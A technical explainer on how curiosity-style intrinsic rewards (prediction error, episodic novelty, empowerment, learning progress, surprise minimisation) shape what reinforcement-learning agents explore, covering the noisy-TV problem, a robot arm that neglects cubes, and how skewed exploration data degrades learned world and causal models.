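A lower discount factor shortens the agent's horizon, which reduces the value of a distant contact. If the green cube were 50 steps away rather than ten, the reward for pushing would have to fall to about 0.008 per step before the agent switched at γ = 0.95, but only to 0.019 at γ = 0.99. The arm's skills could take up to 50 motor actions each, so distances of this size are plausible if the discount applied to each motor action. Wang and colleagues' description of the learning algorithm suggests that it did, but is not conclusive.

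Making the agent more patient has a limited effect, though. In the original example, with the cube ten steps away, raising γ from 0.95 to almost 1 increases the threshold only from 0.091 to 0.095. The upper limit is 2.0/21, the average reward per step over the whole detour. Even an extremely patient agent would stay if pushing kept earning more than that per step. Viteri and colleagues describe a more extreme case of a single reward competing with an endless stream of rewards, in which no discount factor could induce the agent to inspect an alarm.

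Experiments with a reward other than forward-model error give some support for the effect of the horizon. In random network distillation, the agent's reward is the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Burda and colleagues tested it without any game reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. Agents with a discount factor of 0.999, and so a longer horizon, explored more rooms than agents with 0.99, and one run reached 21 rooms. Agents also explored more when rewards beyond the end of a game still counted. But with the game's own reward added, a higher discount factor for the exploration reward hurt exploration.

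**Slow model training.** The delay grows in proportion to the time the model takes to learn the current activity. If the learnable part of the pushing reward took 100,000 steps to shrink by 63% instead of 10,000, every finite delay in the table would be ten times as long. The policy may also lag behind the model. In Kim and colleagues' formal description of the problem, the state includes the agent's whole history and its model's current parameters, so a policy could in principle account for what the model has already learned. But their controller received only recent observations, as is usual. Such a policy can learn that an activity has become less rewarding only if the agent keeps doing it.

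Slow training can also make the detour more attractive. A neural network is unlikely to learn about a collision from a single transition, so bumping into the green cube might give the agent a reward of 2.0 several times. Four such rewards on consecutive steps would raise the value of the detour to about 6.2, slightly more than the value of staying. The conclusion that the agent stays therefore depends heavily on contact being rewarded only once. Nobody has published the rewards for contact and pushing in the robot-arm experiment, so it is not known which case is closer to what happened there.

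The comparison so far assumes that the agent knows the value of both plans. An agent that has never touched the green cube has no reward from which to estimate the value of touching it, so it may keep pushing the red cube even after the reward for pushing has fallen below 0.09.

Such an agent has to make contact by chance. The controller that Schmidhuber described in 1991 chose some of its actions at random, and Wang and colleagues' learning algorithm included a bonus for varying the arm's choices. The arm's skills also made chance contact much more likely. Without them, an agent that picked at random among five movements at each step, and needed ten particular ones in a row to reach the cube, would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

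## How does this differ from the noisy-TV problem?

The noisy-TV problem is one kind of procrastination, in which the agent gets stuck on something random. If a television switches to a random channel at every press of a button, no model can learn to predict the next channel, however much data it gets. The red cube on the robot arm's table is probably different. Its motion depends on contact, friction and speed, so a model could learn to predict at least part of it. Another agent kept marking walls with a gadget whose effect was regular but too complicated for its model. All three agents keep repeating the same interaction, but removing the randomness would reliably stop only the one at the television.

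### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues tested the problem by adding a television to their nine-room maze, which had a reward at the goal. The agent could already move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. They gave it another action that changed the channel at random.

The television drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse-model features, though some long runs still succeeded. Inverse-model features retain the changes of picture because those changes indicate that the agent pressed the button.

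Suppose the television has ten equally likely channels. A perfect model gives each a probability of 1/10, so every press earns

−ln(1/10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats

of surprisal, however often the agent has pressed before. At a discount factor of 0.99, pressing at every step for ever is worth about 230. A new room also surprises the agent, but less on each visit. Burda and colleagues used squared error instead of surprisal, so their agent's rewards were on another scale, but the effect is similar. The best single guess is the average of all ten pictures, which matches none of them.

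In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) found the same weakness in simulated T-shaped mazes. Unpredictable observations, which they call curiosity traps, hindered agents rewarded for prediction error.

### The agent that marked walls

Savinov and colleagues found their case by accident. They trained agents in randomly generated mazes with the simulator's usual actions, which include firing a gadget. An agent with the intrinsic curiosity module learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition.

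Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The curious agent scored 72, while an agent with no reward at all, which acted more or less at random, scored 191. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training and then fell, so its low score wasn't just due to a slow start.

Savinov and colleagues then took the gadget away, but removing this most obvious distraction did little to restore exploration. The curious agent's score rose only to 87, while the agent without rewards scored 217. In videos, the curious agent now tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that the view changes most when the agent moves close to a wall, which makes the next image harder to predict, but they did not test this explanation.

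### Rewarding distance instead of surprise

Savinov and colleagues' remedy, episodic curiosity, rewards the agent for observations that are many steps away from those it remembers, and doesn't predict what will happen next.

The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations from the current episode, stored as short lists of numbers. A neural network estimates whether the agent could get from one observation to another in a few steps. Savinov and colleagues trained it on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience, labeling pairs up to five steps apart "near" and pairs much further apart "far".

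At each step, the network compares the current observation with everything in memory and gives each pair a score between 0 (far) and 1 (near). The method takes the 90th percentile of these scores, C, because the maximum was too sensitive to single mistakes by the network. The reward is

b = α(β − C),

where α sets the scale and β is 0.5 for episodes of fixed length. If C is 0.9, the agent loses 0.4α, and if C is 0.1, it gains 0.4α. Observations with a high enough reward go into the memory, which the agent clears at the end of the episode.

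With episodic curiosity, a new channel earns little reward because it is only one press away from the old one, and the agent's memory eventually contains every channel. A mark on a wall also earns little because it is one action away from the unmarked wall. In the maze without task rewards, the agent with episodic curiosity scored 475 for coverage, more than six times the score of the agent with the curiosity module.

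Savinov and colleagues also tested the method with a television that always filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. The agent could change the picture with a special action. The table gives average scores in a maze where each visit to a distant goal earned 10 points.

| Television | No curiosity | Curiosity module | Episodic curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| 3 pictures | 6.5 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
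| 10 pictures | 8.3 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| 30 pictures | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| New random noise at each press | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Episodic curiosity had the highest average in every version, but with 30 pictures its lead over no curiosity was small. The agent with the curiosity module did worse on average than the agent without curiosity whenever there was a television. A variant of episodic curiosity that kept retraining its network during exploration did better than the one in the table, scoring 40.5 points without a television and 16.8 with 30 pictures.

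The television also hid part of the maze, so distraction doesn't account for all of the loss. In an easier maze, even the agent without curiosity scored only 11.5 with a three-picture television, down from 27.0. A screen that showed new noise at every step, whatever the agent did, had almost the same effect. This noise gave the agent no reason to prefer one place or action to another, so noise can evidently harm an agent without making it procrastinate.

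Other novelty rewards have had mixed results with randomness. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested a later method that also rewards distance in time from remembered observations. The method kept giving larger rewards for a transition that led to a random image than for one that always led to the same image of a handwritten digit. In *Curiosity-Critic*, an agent that used random network distillation on its position was not drawn to the noisy pictures themselves, but late in training it still spent only 52.8% of its time in the part of the grid that it could learn to predict.

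Counting observations doesn't solve the problem either. Viteri and colleagues applied a count-based reward to their machine with an alarm and a random display. The reward for an observation was 1/√(N + 1), where N is how many times the agent had already seen it. The policies that earned the most reward over any horizon of at least 64 steps still skipped the inspection, because playing with the display produces more varied observations.

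Episodic curiosity might not help the robot arm much. A collision with the fixed green cube would bring little reward, because it leaves the gripper about one step from where it was. Pushing the red cube to a new part of the table may produce an arrangement many steps from anything in memory. The reward could therefore encourage the arm to keep pushing the red cube, which the curiosity-driven arm already spent its time on, although this is only a prediction from how the method works.

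### What removing the randomness would do

| Activity | Is the outcome random? | Could more data make it predictable? | Could a better model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing channels | Yes | No | No |
| Marking walls | No | Apparently not, with that model | Yes, in principle |
| Pushing the red cube | Apparently not | Probably in part | Probably to a large extent |

If the television showed its channels in a fixed order, the model could learn to predict the next picture from the current one. The agent would still procrastinate while the model was learning, but the reward for pressing the button would fall towards zero, and the agent would then have to look elsewhere.

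The marks on the walls were already regular, so there was no randomness to remove. The agent would have needed a better model, or a reward that did not depend on predicting the marks.

Stopping the blue cube and the markers on the robot arm's table from drifting would remove all the random motion that Wang and colleagues describe, but the red cube would be as hard to predict as before. Giving the model the red cube's velocity and orientation, or relaxing the limit on the model's predicted standard deviations, would probably help more. Even then, the arm might keep pushing the red cube until the model had learned how it moves.

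Whether an outcome counts as random also depends on what the agent can observe. A simulated television normally picks its channels with a pseudorandom number generator, whose internal state determines every number it produces. A model with access to this state could in principle predict the channels, but the agent sees only the screen, so the channels are random to its model. The red cube's unseen velocity has a similar but smaller effect, though a model could estimate that velocity from two successive positions.

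### Does the cube meet the formal definition?

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* defines the problem for an agent that receives observations instead of the full state of its environment. It splits the next observation o′ into two parts:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε.

The next state s′ and the action a fully determine g(s′, a). The other part, ε, is unlearnable noise that is independent of the environment's dynamics. As ε grows, it dominates the observations, and a reward for prediction error or novelty depends more on the noise and less on anything the agent could learn. The definition covers both noise that is always present and noise that the agent triggers.

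Taken literally, the definition excludes everything on the robot arm's table, because Wang and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state. The observation is then the state itself, and ε is zero. Even the markers' random steps are real changes of position, so they are part of s′.

This reading is too strict, however, because it would also exclude the television in the maze if the current channel counted as part of the state. The same problem arises with the random digit images in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which could also be described as random changes of state.

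It is more useful to read ε more loosely, as any part of the next observation that no model could predict from what the agent has seen and that has no effect on the rest of the environment. The markers then qualify, but they cannot explain the arm's behaviour, because the arm has no influence on them. The blue cube qualifies less clearly, because its random steps determine where it will next block the gripper.

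The red cube is not a noisy TV even on this reading. The model's prediction errors come from how the arm pushes the cube and how the cube slides, which are dynamics the model was supposed to learn. Some of the error may be irreducible with the inputs the model had, but it is not noise independent of the dynamics. The cube does resemble agent-triggered noise in one way, because the arm's own actions raise the error. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the error more data would have removed, so the cube could be closer to a noisy TV in practice than the definition suggests.

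### Losing track of promising places

Agents can also leave things unexplored because they forget about them or cannot get back to them. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls these failures detachment and derailment.

Their example of detachment is an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to turn east and explores all of the east maze. The other half of the west maze would still be rewarding, but the agent has already used up the novelty of the path there. By then, training on the east maze may also have overwritten what its neural network learned about the west maze, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the difficulty as keeping a correct estimate of the reward in a distant area that the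 agent no longer visits.

In derailment, the agent tries to return to a promising place but its own random actions prevent it. Many agents take some random actions to discover new behaviour. If 5% of an agent's actions are random, and a single random action would ruin its attempt to follow a 100-action route, the agent arrives about 0.6% of the time.

A detached agent has used up the intrinsic reward near the places it visits, while a procrastinating agent still gets plenty, so a record of intrinsic reward over time could help tell them apart. Ecoffet and colleagues describe intrinsic reward as nearly always a consumable resource, though the random television is an exception.

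The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version without game-specific knowledge averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. The result supports the diagnosis behind the method but doesn't prove it, because Go-Explore also restored saved states of the game during training, which the earlier agents could not do.

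In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. For comparison, they trained an agent with a reward for reaching rarely visited situations. This agent had still not learned to grasp reliably after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration, although it received intrinsic rewards for touching the object. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to derailment.

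A robot arm can miss important interactions without procrastinating. Derailment is a less likely explanation for the arm that neglected two cubes, because a single reaching or pushing skill could bring its gripper to an object. Detachment is harder to rule out without a record of when the arm touched each cube, but an arm that kept earning reward from the red cube fits procrastination better.

An archive of situations would not necessarily solve the noisy-TV problem. The 2019 version of Go-Explore identified situations by shrinking each game image to 11 by 8 pixels. If a television showing random pictures filled much of the image, each new picture could count as a new situation worth returning to.

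### Does random novelty hold people too?

People may be susceptible to something similar. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, asked participants to find a goal five times by clicking through a network of images. From one image, one action led to one of 50 others at random. From each of those, two actions led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back.

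The three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each participant kept reaching only one of them. Of the 57 people in the analysis, those whose goal was worth only 2 francs had a reason to keep looking for a better one. They spent the most time in the random part, and their searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random part, although they had nothing more to gain.

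Modirshanechi and colleagues compared computer models of this behaviour. A model that rewarded seeing rare images fitted most people's choices better than models that rewarded information or surprise. People thus seemed drawn to the random part more by unfamiliar images than by unpredictable transitions, unlike an agent with a prediction-error reward. The researchers caution that their model, which has about 30 parameters, summarises the behaviour and may not describe how people decide.

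Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people a choice of four guessing games, one of them random and impossible to learn. People who could play as they liked preferred the easiest game and spent 23.4% of their time on the random one, close to the 25% expected by chance. People told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 36.9% of their time on it, possibly because they thought it was a hard game they could still master. Even so, the models that best fitted people's choices across the experiment included a preference for games in which the player was improving.

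Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found preferences for both learning progress and novelty in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where characters were hiding. The hiding places followed noisy but learnable patterns, so the experiment did not test whether pure randomness would have held the children's attention.

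## Do curious agents avoid objects that are hard to predict?

Agents with a prediction-error reward usually seek out objects that are hard to predict. A moving object is harder to predict than the agent's own movements, so an agent that has discovered how to move one tends to keep moving it. It may neglect other objects, but only because it already gets enough reward from this one. For example, the arm that neglected two cubes kept interacting with the cube whose motion its model predicted badly.

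Some intrinsic rewards other than prediction error steer agents towards what is easy to predict or control. This can leave the agent stuck or help it learn things in a sensible order, depending on the reward and the environment.

### Prediction error: from the agent's own motion to objects

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a room ten metres square with one or two objects. The agent had a camera, could move and turn, and could push or twist any object in view within two metres. One network learned how the world responds to the agent's actions, and a second learned to predict the first one's errors. The agent favoured actions for which the second network predicted large errors.

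At first, the agent mostly moved around, as a random agent would. The error fell as the first network learned how the agent moves, then rose again because the agent began seeking out objects. With one object in the room, the agent had it in view and within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.40% for a random policy.

This agent's model inferred the action from the images before and after it. Some of its errors could never go away. For example, it couldn't infer how hard the agent was pressing an object into the floor, because the object looks the same however hard the agent presses. Another version used a forward model, as most curiosity-driven agents do. It showed a much weaker preference for the object, with the object within reach in only 12.8% of frames, though this is still about 30 times the random policy's figure.

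The design also gave the agent a clearer signal in favour of objects than raw errors would have. The second network only sorted errors into large and small, and Haber and colleagues set the boundary so that almost all errors from playing with an object counted as large and almost all from the agent's own motion counted as small.

With two objects in the room, an agent that looked 40 steps ahead eventually gathered both and played with them together, but one that looked only five steps ahead did not. This fits the idea that a short horizon keeps an agent from making detours.

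The time the agent spent with objects improved its model. On interactions with an object, the model identified the applied forces with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for a model trained on a random policy's data. It was almost as good as the random-policy model at inferring the agent's own movements.

### A physical robot that grasped more

In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), Bucher, Schmeckpeper and colleagues found a similar preference in a physical robot, a Baxter arm working with a bin of objects. Its video-prediction model had already learned from recordings of a different arm. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell real sequences from predicted ones, scored how realistic the model's predictions were, and the robot chose the actions whose predicted outcomes scored lowest. This score is a stand-in for prediction error that the robot can compute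 before it acts.

Bucher and colleagues ran the curious policy and a random policy, each for 650 trajectories of 30 steps. Force readings from the gripper showed that the curious policy spent more time grasping objects, though the researchers published them only as a histogram, without percentages. The random policy kept the arm near its starting position, while the curious policy moved it to the edges of the bin, where objects collect. Some of the extra grasping may therefore have come from moving around more.

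A model trained on the curious policy's data predicted better than one trained on random data at all but one of the dataset sizes tested. But the robot did about equally well at control tasks with either model.

### Fixation on one of two cubes

The closest parallel to the arm that neglected two cubes is a simulated JACO arm in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021). The bin below it had slanted walls and held two cubes of the same size, one red and one blue. Prediction error was the arm's only reward during 100,000 episodes of 400 steps each.

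The arm soon began pushing both cubes around equally. After about 15,000 episodes, it came to favor the red cube, around the time it first kept that cube lifted for long. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting strengthened this preference because the cube's height became a new source of prediction error.

The arm kept developing new behaviors. It learned to lift cubes without using the slanted walls, carried them out of the workspace, and balanced them on their edges and corners. After about 80,000 episodes, it started to move both cubes at once, roughly 26 million steps after it first showed a preference for the red cube.

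The arm fixated on one cube but did not avoid objects in general, and the fixation looks more like a long delay than a permanent trap. Since the cubes were the same size, the arm may have preferred the red one only because it happened to lift that one first. The timeline comes from a single run, so it cannot show whether the arm would have preferred the blue cube in another.

The JACO arm's model received the cubes' orientations and velocities, which the model in the three-cube experiment lacked. So an agent can come to strongly prefer one object even when its model has this information.

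### Agents that never get as far as objects

In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) tested several curious agents in a simulated playground where a sliding ball could push four kinds of object. Agents that used the intrinsic curiosity module, random network distillation or ensemble disagreement rarely interacted with the objects and spent most of their time in free space or at the walls. Each result comes from three runs.

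Sancaktar and colleagues built an agent that planned ahead with an ensemble of models representing each object separately. It sought out objects much earlier. After 25 rounds of training, its models' predictions differed most about what would happen near objects. An ensemble of ordinary networks took more than 100 rounds to become similarly useful, and until then its predictions differed widely about the walls.

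The agents that stayed away from objects may have needed more time to run into them by chance. In a second environment, the object-based agent controlled a robot arm and began lifting blocks after about 60,000 steps. The JACO arm didn't begin sustained lifting until about 6 million steps. The two arms and their tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is large enough that researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake a slow start for avoidance.

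### Empowerment favours what is easy to control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. Its one-step form is

E(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)],

where S′ is the next state, A the action, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. The first entropy is high if the agent can reach many different states. The second is low if each action has a reliable result.

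Suppose an agent can push an object in four directions. A cube always goes the way the agent pushes it. A ball goes that way half the time and otherwise rolls in one of the other three directions at random. The cube gives the agent 2 bits of empowerment and the ball only about 0.21. But once the model has learned both objects, a surprisal reward favors the ball, because pushing it earns about 1.79 bits on average and pushing the cube earns nothing.

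Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *ELDEN* that an empowerment agent with several objects to choose from tends to control only the easiest one to manipulate. In their example of a kitchen with a pot, a meatball and a stove, a curious agent would keep rolling the meatball because its path is hard to predict. An empowerment agent would hold on to the pot with the meatball inside, because putting them on the stove means giving up control of both. It would therefore never learn that the stove cooks the meatball.

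This is an argument about incentives. In their main comparison of exploration methods, Wang, Hu and colleagues measured progress on tasks but did not record which objects each agent preferred. Two other studies, one with a robot arm and one in a grid world, provide more direct evidence.

In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied methods that teach an agent a set of distinct skills without giving it a task. One common reward is how much information the agent's states give about which skill it is using. With 16 equally likely skills, this information cannot exceed 4 bits. A robot arm can reach that maximum by moving its gripper to a different place for each skill, so also pushing an object would not increase its reward.

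In a simulated pushing task, an arm trained with this kind of reward learned to move only its gripper and ignored the object. An arm rewarded for travelling far did the same, because moving the gripper already covers plenty of distance. Park and colleagues then changed the distance measure so that transitions unlikely under the agent's current skills counted for more. With this change, the arm learned to move the object too.

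In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested empowerment as a reward in a grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for information gain, the expected improvement in its model, discovered the most states but often slid off the ice into the lava.

How the reward is calculated helps explain why the first agent stayed put. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. If these three actions reliably lead to three different states, empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions, and the agent could get this in its starting corner. Its model also began by assigning every possible next state the same probability after every untried action, so places the agent had never visited seemed to offer no control.

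A second agent, which learned its own representation of the world from images, did somewhat better. With the empowerment reward, it explored the whole starting room in a million steps but never got through the exit. In simpler, deterministic grid worlds, empowerment agents settled into what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", away from walls and lava or close to the start.

This is a fault in an agent that is supposed to learn about its whole environment. Empowerment doesn't shrink as the agent masters an object, so the agent can stay with an easy object for as long as a prediction-error agent watches a random television. Both agents procrastinate, but the empowerment agent does so with something it can already predict.

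The same preference helps in unpredictable surroundings. When obstacles moved at random, the empowerment agents left familiar areas and kept roaming, while the information-gain agents got stuck following the random movements. Agents trained with empowerment in these worlds also did better on new tasks there. In the first grid world, adding the two rewards together made a simple agent more balanced. It explored most of the environment and avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

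### Learning progress puts hard things off

With a learning-progress reward, the agent is rewarded when its model's error falls. It gets no reward for objects that the model already predicts well or for those that are still too hard to learn about. The agent should therefore start with whatever it can learn quickly and move on to harder things as they become learnable.

In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) tried this with a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's playmat. The mat had one toy the robot could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and it could combine a head turn with either of the other two. Its sensors detected whether something was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it.

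About once a second, the robot chose the action that promised the largest fall in prediction error, judging by its past progress in similar situations. It also chose some actions at random, typically one in five. In a typical run, its behaviour went through five phases:

1. It moved at random.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and mostly looked around, learning that many directions contained no objects.
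3. It bit and bashed a lot, but seldom towards the toys.
4. It looked at the toys often and tried both actions on them, without matching the action to the toy.
5. It began to bite the toy it could bite and bash the toy it could bash. At times, these matched actions were 30 times as frequent as under random choice.

In the second phase, the robot was learning something easier before it returned to the toys, so an observer might well have concluded that it was avoiding them. Oudeyer and colleagues saw a similar progression in each of several experiments, though the number and order of the phases varied. They compared the robot's behavior only with random actions, so the experiment does not show whether a prediction-error reward would have led it to the toys earlier or later.

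An agent can sensibly put off hard objects as long as it tries them again later. A toy that produced no progress at first might become learnable once the robot has learned where to look, but the robot discovers this only if it returns to the toy. The random actions ensured that it occasionally returned. Without them, a learning-progress agent could abandon a difficult object after a few unproductive attempts.

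An agent rewarded for learning progress need not stay with simple things for long. Kim and colleagues found that this reward directed their simulated agent's attention to complex behaviour that it could learn to predict. Some later systems apply the same principle to goals that the agent sets itself, which the review *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes as "new yet learnable".

### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

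Surprise-minimising agents come closest to avoiding the unpredictable altogether. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for being in familiar states:

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s under a model fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. This is the state's surprisal with the sign reversed. The reward depends on how familiar the state is, so the agent may avoid a new place even if it could predict exactly what it would find there.

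On a table where nothing moves by itself, the easiest way to earn this reward is to leave everything alone. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may find trivial policies in static environments. They built it for unstable environments, where surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them.

For example, in the computer game Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up unless the player clears them. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly without any reward from the game. Agents that used the intrinsic curiosity module or random network distillation got worse over time because they built ever more varied patterns of blocks. In another test, novelty-seeking rewards led a simulated humanoid to jump off a cliff, while the surprise-minimising humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge.

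Berseth and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied each agent's states were, with a random policy as the baseline. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent lowered entropy by 11.9, while random network distillation raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise-minimising agent lowered it by 2.9 and random network distillation raised it by 17.2. A random player of Berzerk already sees fairly little variety, so minimising surprise requires little skill. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

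The worry that such an agent will find a quiet corner and stay there comes from neuroscience and philosophy, where some theories hold that the brain works to minimise surprise. Critics ask why people and animals do not then find a dark, unchanging room and remain in it, a question Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*.

Artificial agents can learn to avoid things that are hard to predict. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) describes a simulated world with a noisy room and a dark room joined by a door. A policy trained to minimise surprise first learned to go into the dark room. When a competing policy kept trying to bring the agent back to the noise, the first policy learned to shut the door and lock the agent in. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes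 retreating to a dark room as a known weakness of surprise minimisation.

A common reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects food and light would find a dark room very surprising. This can also work in a machine. When Berseth and colleagues gave the Tetris agent's model examples of a board pattern in advance, the agent arranged the blocks to resemble that pattern. But the researchers chose the pattern, so the reply leaves open where a creature's expectations come from.

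Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that minimising prediction error over the long term requires curious actions now, and that these lead the agent out of the dark room. Another Berseth experiment partly supports this. An agent pursued by enemies had to search for doors that moved between episodes, and it accepted more surprise early on to reach a safe room later. But it found this strategy only after the researchers added a separate reward for exploring, and the safe room was itself a quiet place to stay.

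The debate continues partly because these replies address different questions. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark-room problem as a cluster of concerns, including whether surprise minimisation is testable at all and whether it can explain exploration.

Avoiding surprise is a serious fault in an agent that collects data to learn how objects affect one another, because the agent gets the most reward by leaving the objects alone. The same behavior makes sense for a robot that has to keep its balance or stay out of danger.

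### The four rewards compared

| Reward | What the agent seeks | What it neglects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Events its model predicts badly, often moving objects | Objects it has not yet moved, or that pay less than its current activity | Object within reach in 61.1% or 12.8% of frames, against 0.40% at random (Haber and colleagues); preference for one of two equal cubes (Groth and colleagues); little contact with objects in a playground (Sancaktar and colleagues) |
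| Empowerment | States where its actions have many reliable results | Objects that are hard to control, and effects of objects on each other | Agent stayed at its starting point for 10,000 steps (Mantiuk and colleagues); arm with a related reward ignored the object (Park and colleagues) |
| Learning progress | Activities in which its errors are falling | What it has mastered, and what is too hard for now | Robot looked around first and later matched actions to toys, at times 30 times as often as at random (Oudeyer and colleagues) |
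| Surprise minimisation | Familiar, stable states | Anything new, unless it leads to more stability | Near-perfect Tetris (Berseth and colleagues); agent locked in a dark room (*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*) |

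## What does the skew do to the data and to models trained on it?

An agent that spends most of its time on one activity produces a dataset in which other interactions are rare. A model trained on this data can predict those rare interactions poorly and still have a low average error. A planner that uses the model can fail when its plan depends on those interactions. Researchers have seen each of these effects, but mostly in separate experiments. When they reused curious agents' data for other tasks, the results were mixed and often good.

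### How rare contacts get lost in an average

Wang and colleagues' test averages the improvement in prediction over all the collected transitions. If knowing the green cube's position improves the prediction of the end effector's next position by c nats, but only during contact, and contact makes up a fraction f of the data, the score is

f × c.

With c = 1 and an illustrative threshold of 0.01, the graph will have no edge from the green cube to the end effector if contact makes up less than 1% of the data.

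Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't raise the score. If an arm touches the cube in 0.5% of 1.8 million transitions, the model has 9,000 examples of contact to learn from, but the score is still 0.005.

More data can even remove an edge. Suppose an arm collects a million transitions, 12,000 of them with contact, for a score of 0.012. It then collects another million while pushing the red cube. The dataset still contains all 12,000 contacts, but the score falls to 0.006 and the edge disappears.

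The share of the data that must be contact depends on how informative each contact is. If the cube stops the gripper 0.03 short of where the model would otherwise expect it, and the predicted standard deviation is at its limit of 0.01, then c is about 4.5 nats and contact needs to make up only 0.22% of the data. If each contact were a light touch worth 0.1 nats, contact would need to make up 10%.

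Rare contact also tends to lower c, because the network has to learn from examples how the cube's position affects the gripper. If it has few examples, adding the position as an input may hardly improve its prediction. If halving the number of contacts also lowered c from 1 to 0.6, the score would fall by 70%.

Sampling noise plays a smaller part. Wang and colleagues estimated the scores from random batches of 32 held-out transitions. At a contact share of 1%, about 72% of these batches would contain no contact. But they smoothed the scores with a running average over roughly 2,000 batches, so chance would typically move this score by only about 4%.

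### Missing and spurious dependencies

A lower threshold would detect rarer contacts but also add more false edges. With exact probabilities, an irrelevant variable scores zero, but a neural network trained on limited data can pick up coincidences. If one of the markers was on the left of the table during most of the recorded collisions, the network could use the marker's position to help predict when the gripper would stop. Testing on held-out data exposes this only if the held-out transitions don't share the coincidence.

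A passive policy, such as acting at random, does nothing in particular to break such coincidences. The evidence that this matters is weak, though, because the random policy's data led to only about one more false edge than the curious arm's data.

The older method that Wang and colleagues tested applies the same penalty to an edge whether it helps in every transition or in one of a thousand. It therefore made both kinds of mistake, dropping edges that mattered only in rare collisions and using false ones to predict frequent events, such as the markers' movements. Its graphs had about 12 false edges, compared with about two for the newer method on the same data.

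False edges made predictions measurably worse. Wang and colleagues moved the markers to positions that had not occurred in training and tested how well each model predicted everything else. Models that used all the variables became much less accurate. The causal model mostly kept its accuracy, but its predictions got slightly worse in one run where it had learned a false edge from a marker.

Missing edges could do more harm when the model is used for planning. Wang and colleagues' method simplifies the state by discarding every variable that doesn't influence anything the arm controls. If the graph lacked all the edges from the green cube, the method would discard the cube along with the markers, and the planner would have no information about an obstacle in the arm's way.

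Wang and colleagues warn that even a 1% difference in graph accuracy "may severely harm" how well a model generalises, but they did not test this for the curious arm. All the models in their later tasks, which included stacking the red cube on the green one, had learned from data collected with PredDiff, the reward for finding gaps in the graph. The effect of the curious arm's missing edges on such tasks is therefore an inference.

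### Low average error and failed plans

Suppose a model's predictions of the gripper's position are off by 1 mm in free air and by 30 mm when the gripper hits an obstacle. If collisions make up 0.5% of the data, the average error is about 1.1 mm. A model that predicted collisions just as well as free movement would have an average error of 1 mm, which is only slightly lower.

Mean squared error would reveal the problem here, because squaring gives large errors more weight. It would be about 5.5 mm² instead of 1 mm². But if collisions made up only 0.01% of the data, the mean squared error would be about 1.09 mm², and the two models would again look much the same. Testing on held-out data from the same policy doesn't reveal the problem either, because collisions are just as rare in it.

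The error matters much more to a planner whose task requires contact. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses one with a good predicted outcome. This search favours sequences whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones, so an error that is rare in the data can affect most of the chosen plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the underlying problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to be accurate on average but is needed for making good decisions.

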